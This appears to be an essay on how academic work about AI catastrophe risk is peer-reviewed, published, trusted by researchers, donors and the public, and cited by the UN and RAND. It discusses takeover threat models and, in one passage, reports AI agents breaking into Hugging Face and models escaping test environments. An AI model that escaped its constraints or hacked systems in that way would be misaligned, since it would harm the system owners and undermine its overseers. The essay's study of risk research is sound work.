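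They could also ask where the seven characteristics come from. Baum took the first six from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book that no journal refereed, and added the seventh as a catch-all. He found that the requirements in several later accounts of AI takeover fit into his list, but the evidence for the model's structure is still other people's theories. He is honest about the list's limits, warning that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

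Baum's comparison of policies also falls within the journal's field. Yudkowsky had proposed a worldwide ban on more powerful models, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. Baum objects that this could raise the risk of nuclear war, because some of the countries that lead in AI have nuclear weapons. Risk analysts have studied trade-offs between risks for decades, and referees in the field are probably better judges of this point than most machine learning researchers.

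A referee from machine learning would probably have asked Baum to rewrite his discussion of goals. An LLM produces text in small pieces called tokens, and Baum says that its goal is to identify the best token. In his example of a rapid takeover, a model therefore turns the whole world into a factory for choosing tokens. But identifying the best token is the objective developers use to train the model, and the trained model need not have it as a goal. The usual argument for AI catastrophe depends on this difference. Baum mentions in a footnote that some researchers refer to an LLM's objective rather than its goal, but he treats this as a matter of terminology.

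Referees would also have needed this expertise to assess Baum's suggestion that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, has fundamental limits. He reports that some experts thought larger models trained on more data would become extremely capable, while others thought AI needed new methods. He also cites a forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. Baum thought the risk was low, partly because of these "seemingly fundamental limitations", but he told readers not to rely on any one expert, himself included.

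A machine learning referee might not have improved this part much. The verdict would have depended on whether the editor chose a sceptic of deep learning, who would have approved it, or an enthusiast, who would have objected.

Many of Baum's sources for technical evidence are preprints, and he warns that research on LLMs often appears without peer review and may be less reliable. Readers who trust his assessment because *Risk Analysis* published it are still relying on those preprints.

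### Baum's judgements in 2026

Most of the gaps Baum described have since narrowed a great deal. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks require planning. He thought LLMs could not hack autonomously to escape constraints, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did roughly that. He described LLMs as tools for human scientists, and AI has since proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

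Baum also wrote that he would be much more worried if existing LLMs were doing most of the work of developing new ones. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so his condition is at least close to being met.

His assessment of the 2024 models still looks right, and no AI has taken over since. His suggestion that deep learning's limits would keep later models far from these abilities looks wrong, though he hedged it by pointing to the surprises that earlier models had produced. He also thought the danger might come mainly from systems that combine an LLM with other software. Today's agents, which use an LLM to operate other programs, fit that description fairly well.

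The most useful part of the article is probably its advice on monitoring. Baum wanted governments to watch for increases in the seven characteristics and to respond more aggressively if they saw them, possibly by halting research until it was safe to continue. By his list, several of the characteristics should now be causing concern. But he never said how large an increase should prompt a response, who should watch for it or how quickly anyone should act. Engineers who monitor a dam decide in advance which water level will trigger an evacuation. A referee who knew nothing about neural networks could have asked Baum for a similar trigger, such as a rule that research must pause if a model escapes from a test environment.

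### Seven desk rejections and a publication

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, had a harder time with journals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) compares possible results of transformative AI, from extreme abundance to extinction. Transformative AI means AI that could outperform people at every economically valuable task, and "p(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. They conclude that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that the world spends too little.

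A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why an argument like this doesn't need a precise probability. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and would eliminate the risk of extinction, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, for a total of $8 quadrillion. The programme is then worth its cost if the risk is above one in 80,000, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% should both support it. The result depends on how well the programme works. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to one in 800, and if it removed none, no probability would justify the cost.

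The preprint came out in March 2025. Growiec says that conference and seminar audiences received it well, but by November seven journals had rejected it without sending it to referees. *Futures* said that the results might be interesting but that the topic "falls outside of the scope of this journal". The next journal sent the paper to two referees before rejecting it.

One referee called the probabilities highly subjective and without empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody could measure p(doom) without a record of past extinctions, and that the conclusion holds even for very small probabilities. He is right about the probability of extinction, but the referee could still have asked for evidence that spending on safety reduces the risk.

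The same referee found the definitions of alignment and "correctability" too abstract, with no practical way to implement them. The authors had written "corrigibility", a standard term in alignment research for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The slip suggests that the referee didn't know the field. Critics of the policy journals worry that such referees will accept bad papers, but these referees can also reject papers for bad reasons. Demanding a working method from an economics paper makes little sense when alignment researchers don't have one yet.

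The referee also thought the assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed was too absolute. Growiec joked that action heroes such as John Connor might win. The objection was fair, and the authors could have answered it numerically. In the calculation above, a 50% chance of recovering would halve the programme's benefit and raise the threshold to one in 40,000.

The paper has since been published in *Economic Modelling*. Growiec lists it in volume 163, and RePEc lists it in the journal's 2026 contents, among articles on crude oil prices, pension savings and flat taxes. In their revision of April 2026, only five months after Growiec's complaint, the authors thank the editor Angus Chu and two anonymous reviewers. The paper therefore reached mainstream economists, who are less likely than readers of *Futures* to have seen the argument before.

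### Do these rejections answer the critics?

*Futures* called the paper out of scope, which counts a little against the charge that policy journals print any speculation about AI catastrophe. This shows little about the journal's standards, because a decision about scope isn't a judgment of quality. The decision is still odd, since *Futures* had published two special issues on catastrophe. Growiec doesn't name the other journals. Several were probably economics journals, since the authors are economists, and those rejections would not be evidence about policy journals.

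It is also unclear whether seven desk rejections are unusual. If journals desk-rejected half of economic theory papers, fewer than one in a hundred would be desk-rejected seven times in a row. If they desk-rejected 80%, about one in five would be. Without the rate for economic theory papers on other subjects, we can't tell whether editors were avoiding the subject of extinction or being as selective as usual.

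Growiec believes that the subject itself frightens editors, and suggests that people prefer not to think about their own deaths. His other explanation, that journals prefer empirical papers, seems more likely to me.

In a later comment, Growiec added that reviewers dislike unfamiliar approaches and that editors avoid risk. His own record is more mixed than this suggests, since the journal *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* had already published his *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024), accepting it eight months after receiving it.

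This is Growiec's side of the story. He campaigns publicly on AI risk, calls himself a doomer, and chose which lines of the reports to quote. The editors have not given their version. Authors who come to agree with a rejection rarely write about it.

Persistence also affects how much a reader can infer from publication. *Foresight* reports an acceptance rate of 18%. If this paper had that chance at every journal, and *Economic Modelling* was the ninth it was submitted to, the chance that at least one of the nine would accept it was 83%. A persistent author can therefore get many papers published even when every journal is strict.

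### Resistance from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp met resistance from colleagues before any journal was involved. When they released *Democratising Risk*, their critique of how researchers study existential risk, they said it was the 28th version and that more than 20 people had reviewed it. They had picked about half of the reviewers because they expected disagreement.

Cremer and Kemp reported losing sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They said some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely for fear that it would offend the funders the field depended on. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified. They also thought that reviewers demanded far more evidence from them than from authors with orthodox views, and that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism were likely to react worse.

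However, Cremer and Kemp thanked many effective altruists who had argued with them carefully and improved the paper. One reader responded to their account by offering to fund more criticism.

In a small field, the people best qualified to referee a paper are often the author's colleagues and may share a funder. If an editor asks them to review a critical paper, their reports may be harsher than it deserves, but outsiders may reply that the subject isn't worth criticizing, as Thorstad was told. Cremer and Kemp could compare their own paper's treatment only with their impression of how others fared. An editor with access to a journal's files could make a better comparison, between the reports on critical and supportive papers.

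### How long publication takes

The dates on these papers give a rough idea of the delay.

| Paper | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Global Policy* | Draft from 2011 | Issue of February 2013 | 13 to 25 months |
| Growiec, *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* | Received 6 July 2023 | Online 10 July 2024 | 12 months |
| Baum, *Risk Analysis* | Final manuscript, 3 July 2024 | Issue of April 2025 | 9 months |
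| Growiec and Prettner, *Economic Modelling* | Preprint, March 2025 | Replication files, 29 May 2026 | 14 months |

These intervals cover different stages. Baum's nine months exclude refereeing, and his article was already online in 2024. Growiec and Prettner's fourteen months include the time they lost to rejections. Growiec's earlier paper spent eight of its twelve months in refereeing and revision, and the other four between acceptance and publication.

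The delay did not weaken Bostrom's argument, since Parfit's comparison was as good in 2013 as in 2011, but it did age Baum's evidence. The paper with the test of reversed sentences dates from March 2023, so it was 16 months old when he finished his manuscript and 25 months old when the printed issue came out. Critics of the literature have the same problem. Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024 and published in 2026.

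Growiec argues that AI changes so quickly that data on one model are out of date by the time economists have analysed them, so journals should also publish theoretical work on scenarios that haven't happened. Baum's article suggests another solution. A journal could referee his list of characteristics and his equation once, since neither depends on a particular model, and he or anyone else could then repeat the comparison online whenever a major new model appears.

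### A dedicated journal

Growiec proposes a new journal as the remedy and insists that it be mainstream, indexed in Scopus and Web of Science, with an official impact factor. Another participant in the discussion preferred a journal of transformative AI that would welcome many viewpoints, because one devoted to existential risk from AI might look too niche. Jehn and colleagues also want a new journal, but for the wider field of catastrophic risk.

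A new journal takes time to be indexed and to get an impact factor. If it launched in January 2027, it would not have until 2029 the two full years of articles required for an impact factor. An economist who needs a respectable publication before then would still do better with *Economic Modelling*.

In a journal about AI, Baum would probably have had a referee who knew how developers train language models, and Growiec and Prettner would at least not have heard that their topic was out of scope. Bostrom would have lost readers, because the people who took up his idea mostly worked on climate, sustainability and global governance, and few of them would have opened such a journal.

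A dedicated journal would also draw its referees from the community that Cremer and Kemp describe. Its editors could reduce the danger by sending each paper to one specialist from inside the field and one from outside, and by publishing the reports without the author's or referees' names. Readers could then see whether critics had to meet a higher standard.

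## How researchers, funders and the public respond to peer-reviewed AI risk work

Peer review can make an argument more credible only to readers who notice that it was reviewed, know what that means and care. Machine learning researchers, academics, newspaper readers and donors differ a lot in all three respects.

### Machine learning researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine learning researchers to read and rate some introductions to AI safety. They picked participants at random from researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and asked them how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Most texts had 28 readers, and a few had 29 or 30.

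Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reported that the machine learning researchers in their study preferred texts aimed at their own field. Machine learning researchers had written most of these texts, which were more technical and less philosophical than the rest. Two essays that argued most directly for existential risk, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, were unpopular. One commenter hoped someone would find or write a text that persuaded these researchers and also stated the main worry plainly.

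The pilot was small, and the features that correlated with approval also correlated with each other. The researchers may have liked the technical content, trusted authors from their own field, or enjoyed texts that assumed knowledge they already had. Length could also matter, since Carlsmith's report takes more than an hour to read and the same commenter doubted that many participants had finished it. Gates and Burns did not compare venues, so their results don't show whether a journal's name would have helped.

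Still, the results are discouraging for the policy journals. A typical *Futures* article on AI catastrophe is philosophical, and neither its author nor its intended readers train models. If the preferences in the pilot are representative, machine learning researchers would probably dislike such an article even if it had been refereed well.

The pilot is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from around the release of ChatGPT, before the public statements of 2023. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal.

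Bostrom had set out that idea under that name in 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, a peer-reviewed journal. It is one of the field's central arguments, but thirteen years later about four in five of these experts hadn't heard the term. At least 57% (78 minus 21) hadn't heard it but were concerned about catastrophe or thought their colleagues should be. Most of them must have come to that view some other way than by reading the academic literature closely.

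The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Better communication might therefore change minds, which would support the case for publication. But the pattern could also arise because people who already think a worry is silly have little reason to read about it.

Conversation may work better than any text. Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about AI's future and risks, and five to six months later 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a high figure for one conversation, but people were reporting to the project that had interviewed them, and nobody gave a similar group a journal article for comparison. The result fits Muehlhauser's remark that a few hours of talk can cover more ground than a 20-page paper.

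### The public and the peer-review label

In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) report five studies, run in Germany and the United States, that tested whether people outside science trust peer-reviewed findings more than preprints. In the first two, participants found both equally credible. In the others, participants first read an explanation of peer review and then trusted preprints less. A shortened explanation had the same effect.

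So the label made no detectable difference until someone explained it. If this holds for AI, newspaper readers who are told that a warning comes from a peer-reviewed journal will trust it about as much as one from a preprint. Years of work on referees' comments may have improved the argument, but they won't have made these readers trust it more.

Explanations do not always work, either. Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of telling people that a finding about COVID-19 was uncertain: hedging the wording of the news article and disclosing that the research was a preprint. Hedging had an effect, but disclosure changed neither what people thought of the article nor their attitudes to vaccines, probably because most participants didn't know what a preprint was. In their written answers, even those who had just read a brief explanation showed a limited understanding of the word.

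*What do the public think of preprints?* (The Publication Plan, 2025) reports similar results from a larger study, in which researchers gave more than 1,700 US adults adapted versions of real news articles about preprints. Afterwards, only 30% of participants, and 17% of those who were not students, could define "preprint" in a way that showed some understanding. Some versions of the articles defined the term and stated that the findings had not been peer reviewed, but this helped hardly anyone except the students. A PLOS blog commentary on this research describes people who took "preprint" to mean complete and credible information because they wrongly assumed it was a journal article released before the printed copy.

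Alice Fleerackers, one of the researchers, concluded in the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?* that labelling research this way "doesn't seem to move the needle". She and Ratcliff advise journalists to explain how peer review works and warn readers that the findings may change.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A warning can make people warier even if they still can't define "preprint", so the study of 1,700 adults could have missed the kind of effect that Wingen and colleagues measured. The vaccine experiment is harder to reconcile, because it did measure what people thought of the article. Perhaps people overlook a sentence about preprints in the middle of a news story more easily than an explanation they have to read first. The Publication Plan also describes a study in which an article's wider framing affected its credibility more than disclosing that the research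 was a preprint. On that evidence, a journalist's tone matters more than where the paper was published.

### Students and academics

Students are closer to the academic audience. In *Students' Perceptions of Preprints Discovered in Google*, Cataldo had 116 students, from high school to graduate school, judge sources in a simulated Google search. Signs of peer review affected how credible they found a source, but had little or no effect on whether they found it helpful or would cite it. Most did not recognize the preprints as preprints.

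Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how much readers trust a paper. Publication in *AI & Society* could make a paper more credible to every lawyer who reads it without increasing its citations, if those lawyers cite whatever helps their own arguments. Authors might also cite a refereed paper to satisfy a reviewer while privately thinking little of it.

Professional academics probably react more strongly to peer review than the other groups, because they know what it is. Thorstad thinks most of them dismiss confident claims about AI killing everyone that haven't been peer-reviewed. But academics also know the journals. A philosophy professor may think of *Foresight* as a place where philosophers don't publish, whereas a member of the public would notice only that the paper was peer-reviewed. The experiments by Wingen and Ratcliff compared preprints with refereed work or disclosed preprint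 status, but they did not compare different journals, as a professor would.

They also dealt with findings, such as results from psychology or vaccine research, whereas an article on AI catastrophe is usually an argument about something that hasn't happened. Readers may care less about peer review when they can follow an argument themselves, or more if the conclusion sounds outlandish.

### A donor who read the papers

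From 2016 to 2021, an investor writing under a pseudonym read much of each year's research on AI safety and advised donors on where to give. He compared what each research group had produced with what it had spent, roughly as a securities analyst would assess companies. He put some of his own donation decisions in code so that readers would reach their own conclusions first.

He was a committed supporter of the cause who had friends at many of the organisations and had interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His reviews therefore can't show that a paper won over a sceptic, but they do show what a well-informed donor looked for, which did not include peer review.

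In 2018 he argued that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, mainly through good technical work rather than popular or political writing. He thought that strategy papers, the main product of the policy journals, seldom changed his mind any more. He also complained that the field's new respectability had attracted a lot of poor work, such as papers that amounted to suggesting that machine learning should learn ethics. He thought that conventional peer review was extremely bad at dealing with this, and that the habit of politely ignoring weak papers left each reader to find out separately which ones to skip.

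He thought journals could also do harm by putting research behind a paywall. The author gains a little prestige but loses many readers. Computer scientists mostly avoid this by posting everything on arXiv, but some people who wrote strategy papers did not.

Peer review may also make a paper less clear to specialists. In 2021 he praised a technical paper on AI systems that learn by imitating a person, but noticed that it never used the standard term for the danger it addressed, namely that a trained system might pursue goals of its own. The accompanying forum post used the term. He suspected that the referees were responsible for the omission, but had no evidence.

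### His verdicts on papers from the policy journals

The reviews cover at least eight papers from the policy journals, including six that critics and supporters of this literature have already brought up. The other two are "Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives", a *Risk Analysis* article on why societies neglect unlikely disasters, and "Long-term trajectories of human civilization", which Baum and many co-authors published in *Foresight*.

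| Paper | Journal | The donor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Baum on promoting safe AI | *AI & Society* | Insightful and practical; it changed his own thinking |
| Baum on reconciling near-term and long-term camps | *AI & Society* | Doubted that either camp would agree to it |
| Baum on whose values an AI should follow | *AI & Society* | Not fully convinced, but liked the discussion of who should count |
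| Baum and colleagues on long-term trajectories | *Foresight* | Could become the standard reference on the topic |
| Bostrom on openness in AI development | *Global Policy* | Thorough, but the people it concerned might ignore it |
| Bostrom on the vulnerable world | *Global Policy* | Added little, considering who wrote it |
| Liu and colleagues on vulnerability and exposure | *Futures* | Useful mainly for a framing that suits policymakers |
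| "Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives" | *Risk Analysis* | Solid economics, unlikely to make much difference to AI risk |

His verdicts on the eight were mixed. He found one important to his own views and expected another to become a standard work. Nothing here suggests that he considered the policy journals a place for weak work.

The more telling fact is that he read at least six of the eight papers as free copies, from authors' websites or a preprint server, and some of them well before the journal version came out. All three of Baum's *AI & Society* articles were available as preprints. He reviewed one in 2016 and the other two in 2017, and the last did not appear in the journal until 2020, so any good opinion he formed of Baum's work did not come from the journal's name. He considered what a journal might add only once, in 2016, when he wrote that Bostrom's paper on openness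 could benefit from the extra prestige. *Global Policy* published it the next year.

### Where the money went

The papers did bring in some money. The donor gave GCRI, Baum's institute, a small contribution in 2016, a significant one in 2017 and another in 2018. He was impressed by how much it produced on a budget of between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, and in 2018 he rated it much better value than the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Adam Gleave also gave GCRI money after winning a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it all goes. Gleave liked the work on nuclear war but recommended that GCRI publish fewer, better papers. GCRI replied that it had made changes to do so.

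Both men gave money because of what they had read. The donor's treatment of two other organisations suggests that he cared much more about whether he could read the research than whether anyone had refereed it. In 2016 the Cambridge centre told him that it had several papers in peer review but could not share them. He replied that he couldn't give it credit for papers he couldn't see, and urged it to release work before peer review was finished. Two years later MIRI decided to keep most of its new results secret, and he stopped donating to it after years of support. He had earlier told MIRI's researchers that even people who don't value peer review should write up their results as papers, because outsiders can't judge scattered forum posts.

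Peer review therefore cost the Cambridge centre something with this donor, at least for a year. A preprint would have avoided the problem.

Larger funders can pay for their own technical review. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer was impressed by "Logical Induction", a mathematical preprint on how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved. That grant exceeded the roughly $1.5 million GCRI spent in total from 2015 to 2021, though GCRI published steadily in journals throughout and MIRI mostly did not. The comparison is rough, since MIRI was older, had a famous founder and later received large donations in cryptocurrency. But if journal articles were an important way to raise money from donors who cared about AI risk, GCRI should have raised more.

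Funders with no prior commitment to the cause might give more weight to a journal's name, but the two examples on record do little to show whether they do. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in every discipline, gave £10 million for a new Cambridge institute on the future of intelligence. The existing Cambridge centre had helped to win the grant, and a year later it still had no published research on its website. The university's name and the standing of the people involved probably counted for more than any article. GCRI had grants from the US Department of Homeland Security until about 2017. Support from an outside funder like this could be a sign of credibility, but the department may have funded Baum's colleagues for their skill in risk analysis and never looked at where they published on AI.

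### Is respectability always welcome?

The donor hoped that the credibility and prestige of good research would attract more people to the field. One reader of his 2020 review thought this was a mistake. The reader compared a research field to a large company or piece of software, where each addition makes careful work harder amid the mess. He thought people drawn by prestige would add to the mess and might not care about the original problem.

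Another reader shared the worry that newcomers could divert the field, but said respectability would bring in some people who care about the problem and are too agreeable to work on it until it becomes acceptable. She doubted that bad papers get in the way much, since researchers doing deep work tend to ignore most of what others publish.

Peer-reviewed AI risk work could plausibly attract careerists and also reassure hesitant engineers that the subject has become acceptable. Policy journals may have less of either effect than a machine learning conference would, because an article in *Foresight* offers an ambitious young engineer nothing and is unlikely to reassure a hesitant one.

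### Testing the name of a journal

None of this evidence comes from comparing the same paper in different journals. Gates and Burns changed the text, the experiments on preprints changed the label or the explanation, and the donor read what interested him. Any estimate of what the name *Global Policy* adds to a paper is therefore an inference from related results.

Researchers could directly test, at low cost, whether the place of publication affects how credible readers find an argument. They could give all participants the same two-page summary of an argument about AI catastrophe, but tell a third that it came from a preprint, a third that it came from *Foresight*, and a third that it came from ICML. Participants would rate its credibility from 1 to 7 and then learn where it actually came from.

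The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, when individual ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, each group needs about 16(*s*/*d*)² people. If *s* is 1.5, detecting a half-point difference takes 144 people per group, or 432 across three groups. With the 28 readers of the 2022 pilot split into two groups of 14, the researchers would have the same chance only if the name shifted the average rating by about 1.6 points out of 7.

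It would be easy to find 432 members of the public, but the preprint experiments suggest that they would rate the three versions nearly the same. Academics would be more interesting to test because their ratings might depend on their field. A lawyer might trust the *Foresight* version more than the preprint, while a machine learning researcher might trust those two equally and prefer the ICML version. The text should also come in two forms, one that depends on a claim about how models learn and one that depends on a claim about how governments behave. If the name *Foresight* raised trust in both forms equally, readers would be crediting its referees with checking a claim that those referees may not have been able to check.

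## Use of these papers by governments and international bodies

Officials may cite a journal article in passing, adopt one of its concepts or definitions, or act on its recommendations. Citations are easy to count but are weak evidence of influence on their own. Acting on a recommendation matters much more, but it is hard to trace to an article because ministers seldom record where their ideas came from.

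### A United Nations briefing note

In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a note on hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) started from the two bodies' list of 302 hazards, which includes floods, pesticides and invasive species. They asked experts which hazards on the list could escalate, and used 254 responses. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39.

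AI was missing from the list. Respondents pointed this out, so Stauffer and colleagues discussed AI separately, alongside climate change, as a process that makes other hazards worse.

By an original hand count, endnotes 1 to 73 cite seven articles from *Futures* and none from the other five policy journals. That is almost 10% of the sources, compared with 0.5% or less in the three alignment reference lists. Only one of the seven articles is about AI, compared with about 18 of all 73 sources.

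The one exception is "The transformative potential of artificial intelligence" (2022), by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone. Stauffer and colleagues cite it when they warn that AI could have worldwide effects before it reaches superhuman general intelligence, and again when they call AI transformative because it is a general-purpose technology. They also took the heading of their section on AI from that idea. This is a fairly good example of a policy journal's AI paper supplying a concept to an official document. However, they cite a 2018 research agenda from Oxford, published as an institute's report, for the same point, so they might have used the concept even if *Futures* had rejected the article.

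The note also takes its definition of existential risk from *Futures*. Stauffer and colleagues cite a 2021 article on climate change in the journal and define an existential risk as any event that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Their most dramatic claim about AI is that it poses an existential risk in its own right, and for this they cite an earlier UNDRR study with the same lead author.

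The *Futures* articles probably reached the UN through colleagues of the researchers who wrote them, rather than through an official who read the journal. UNDRR's *Hazards with escalation potential* page names four organisations behind the note, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Switzerland. Two of the note's seven authors worked at the Cambridge centre and two at the Simon Institute, which also paid for the literature review and the survey. Researchers at the Cambridge centre led at least three of the seven *Futures* articles that the note cites.

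### The review behind the note

To prepare the note, UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned an introduction to the subject from Sundaram and Mani at Cambridge, who published it two years later as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The paper lists 61 references, six of them from policy journals: three from *Futures*, two from *Risk Analysis* and one from *Global Policy*. None is specifically about AI.

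They also reproduce a diagram from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Reproducing the diagram is a more substantial use than most citations, but they left the article out of their reference list, so a citation database would probably miss it.

Sundaram and Mani describe at some length the two *Futures* papers from 2018 that proposed studying vulnerability and critical systems as well as hazards. Stauffer and colleagues also organised the note around hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but took these terms from UNDRR's glossary. Disaster researchers had used them for years, so here the existential risk field was catching up with its official audience. Stauffer and colleagues remark that the field's literature still concentrates on hazards.

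An international body also has to consider whose views the literature represents. In Sundaram and Mani's Scopus search, American and British authors accounted for 64.8% of the publications and African authors for 1.1%. They write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their appendix lists one in Kyoto and one at Peking University. Peer review in a British or American journal does little to reassure a government that thinks the field has overlooked its region.

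### The American assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed by the United States Congress in 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks. The agencies asked the think tank RAND for help. RAND's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

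Their chapter on AI cites two articles from *AI & Society*. One is "Racing to the precipice", the mathematical model of competing AI developers. They cite it only in passing, for the general point that competition speeds up development, which does not depend on the article's mathematics.

The other is "Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe" (2023), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Willis and colleagues cite it for the distinction at the center of their account of the danger, between someone using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose and an AI system influencing critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. Bareis and colleagues instead discuss the article's estimate that language agents could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Willis and colleagues don't mention that estimate where they cite the article, and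 they explain in their methods chapter why they don't focus on probabilities. These analysts seem to have been selective about what they used, although critics fear that a journal's name will lead governments to accept shaky estimates.

The table gives the original hand counts for the three documents. The RAND figures cover the entries from Agudo to Schaeffer in the AI chapter's alphabetical reference list.

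| Document | References counted | From the six policy journals | Of those, mainly about AI | arXiv preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stauffer and colleagues | 73 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Sundaram and Mani | 61 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Willis and colleagues, AI chapter | 92 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Governments and international bodies cite the policy journals most often in documents about catastrophe in general. In the assessment's chapter on AI, preprints outnumber articles from these journals three to one. Elsewhere in the assessment, Willis and colleagues cite "Long-term trajectories of human civilization" only for a remark on how fast civilisations might collapse, though one donor had expected the *Foresight* article to become a standard reference.

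The analysts for the government assessment searched Scopus, Web of Science, Academic Search Complete and an index of preprints for literature. Indexing let them find an article in *AI & Society*, but they could also find a preprint, so publishing in the journal offered less of an advantage than if they had searched only refereed work.

They write that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk. This affects their advice, because they recommend that governments develop plans for a risk once there is adequate evidence about it, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty. In their table of possible measures, the entry for responding to and recovering from an AI catastrophe reads "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. Better papers might have reduced that uncertainty enough for them to suggest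 measures.

### What officials did with the definitions

Congress adopted the term "existential risk" but changed its meaning. The 2022 Act defines it as the potential for human extinction. Bostrom would also call it an existential catastrophe if an AI system took permanent control of the world and kept everyone alive but never let people make an important decision again, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. That outcome is not an existential catastrophe under the Act, but it could count as a global catastrophe, which the Act defines much more loosely as something that sets back human civilisation.

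Willis and colleagues partly restored the broader meaning by including well-being and institutional stability among the consequences they considered. They credit Bostrom with starting the growth of academic research on existential risk, citing his 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. So, at least in this document, the best-known concept that governments took from this field reached them without help from the six policy journals.

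Officials also adopted some of the field's weaker conventions. Stauffer and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but acknowledge that the figure is arbitrary. An older threshold, from the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, was 10 million deaths. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about that many people every year. Neither threshold originated in a policy journal, where referees might have asked for a justification.

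### Has anyone acted on a recommendation?

These documents contain no clear case of a government acting on a policy journal's paper about AI catastrophe. The nearest candidate is a 2020 paper on existential risk in general. In it, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued in *Risk Analysis* that existential risks should concern international policymakers, and that reducing them is a global public good, one that benefits every country whether or not it contributes. A year later, the UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* described catastrophic risks as the opposite of global public goods and called for an effort to define and identify those risks.

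The resemblance is suggestive, but the UN had talked about global public goods long before 2020, and a pandemic was under way. Sundaram and Mani themselves attribute some of the new official interest to COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.

The United Nations produced its *Global Risk Report* after its own *Our Common Agenda* proposed one. UNDRR also held a session on the briefing note in November 2023, which DKKV, a German disaster reduction network, advertised as a call for policymakers to fill gaps in the governance of these hazards. Stauffer and colleagues had suggested that their findings could inform a revision of the hazard list. Adding AI to a revised list would mean acting on the note's recommendation, but the single *Futures* article on AI would deserve little of the credit.

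Willis and colleagues recommend more federal funding for research on catastrophic risk. Bostrom recommended more research in a *Global Policy* paper eleven years earlier, but researchers in most fields do so, and the similarity is therefore poor evidence that his paper influenced their recommendation.

### The rival explanation

Governments may have started to worry about AI because of ChatGPT and the scientists' public statements of 2023, with journal papers playing little part.

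If this explanation is right, official interest should have jumped in 2023 and focused on AI in particular, with officials repeating the scientists' public statements and citing their preprints. If the journals were the main cause, interest should have grown earlier and more gradually, with officials using the journals' concepts and citing their articles.

| Date | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
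| 2013 | Bostrom's article in *Global Policy* | Existential risk |
| 2020 | Boyd and Wilson's article in *Risk Analysis* | Existential risk |
| 2021 | The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* discusses existential risk for the first time; *Our Common Agenda* appears | Catastrophe in general |
| September 2022 | First expert consultation for the UN note | Catastrophe in general |
| 2022 | Congress passes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Catastrophe in general |
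| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | AI |
| 17 March 2023 | Second expert consultation for the UN note, after the survey | Catastrophe in general, with AI added |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause | AI |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | AI |
| September 2023 | The President of the European Commission repeats the statement's warning | AI |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain | AI |

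Each explanation seems right about a different part of this sequence. American and UN officials were already discussing existential risk in 2021 and 2022, so the statements of 2023 can't have introduced them to the idea. The experts who told UNDRR that AI was missing from its list had also done so before the open letter came out, if only by days. (ChatGPT may have influenced them, since it appeared between the two consultations.)

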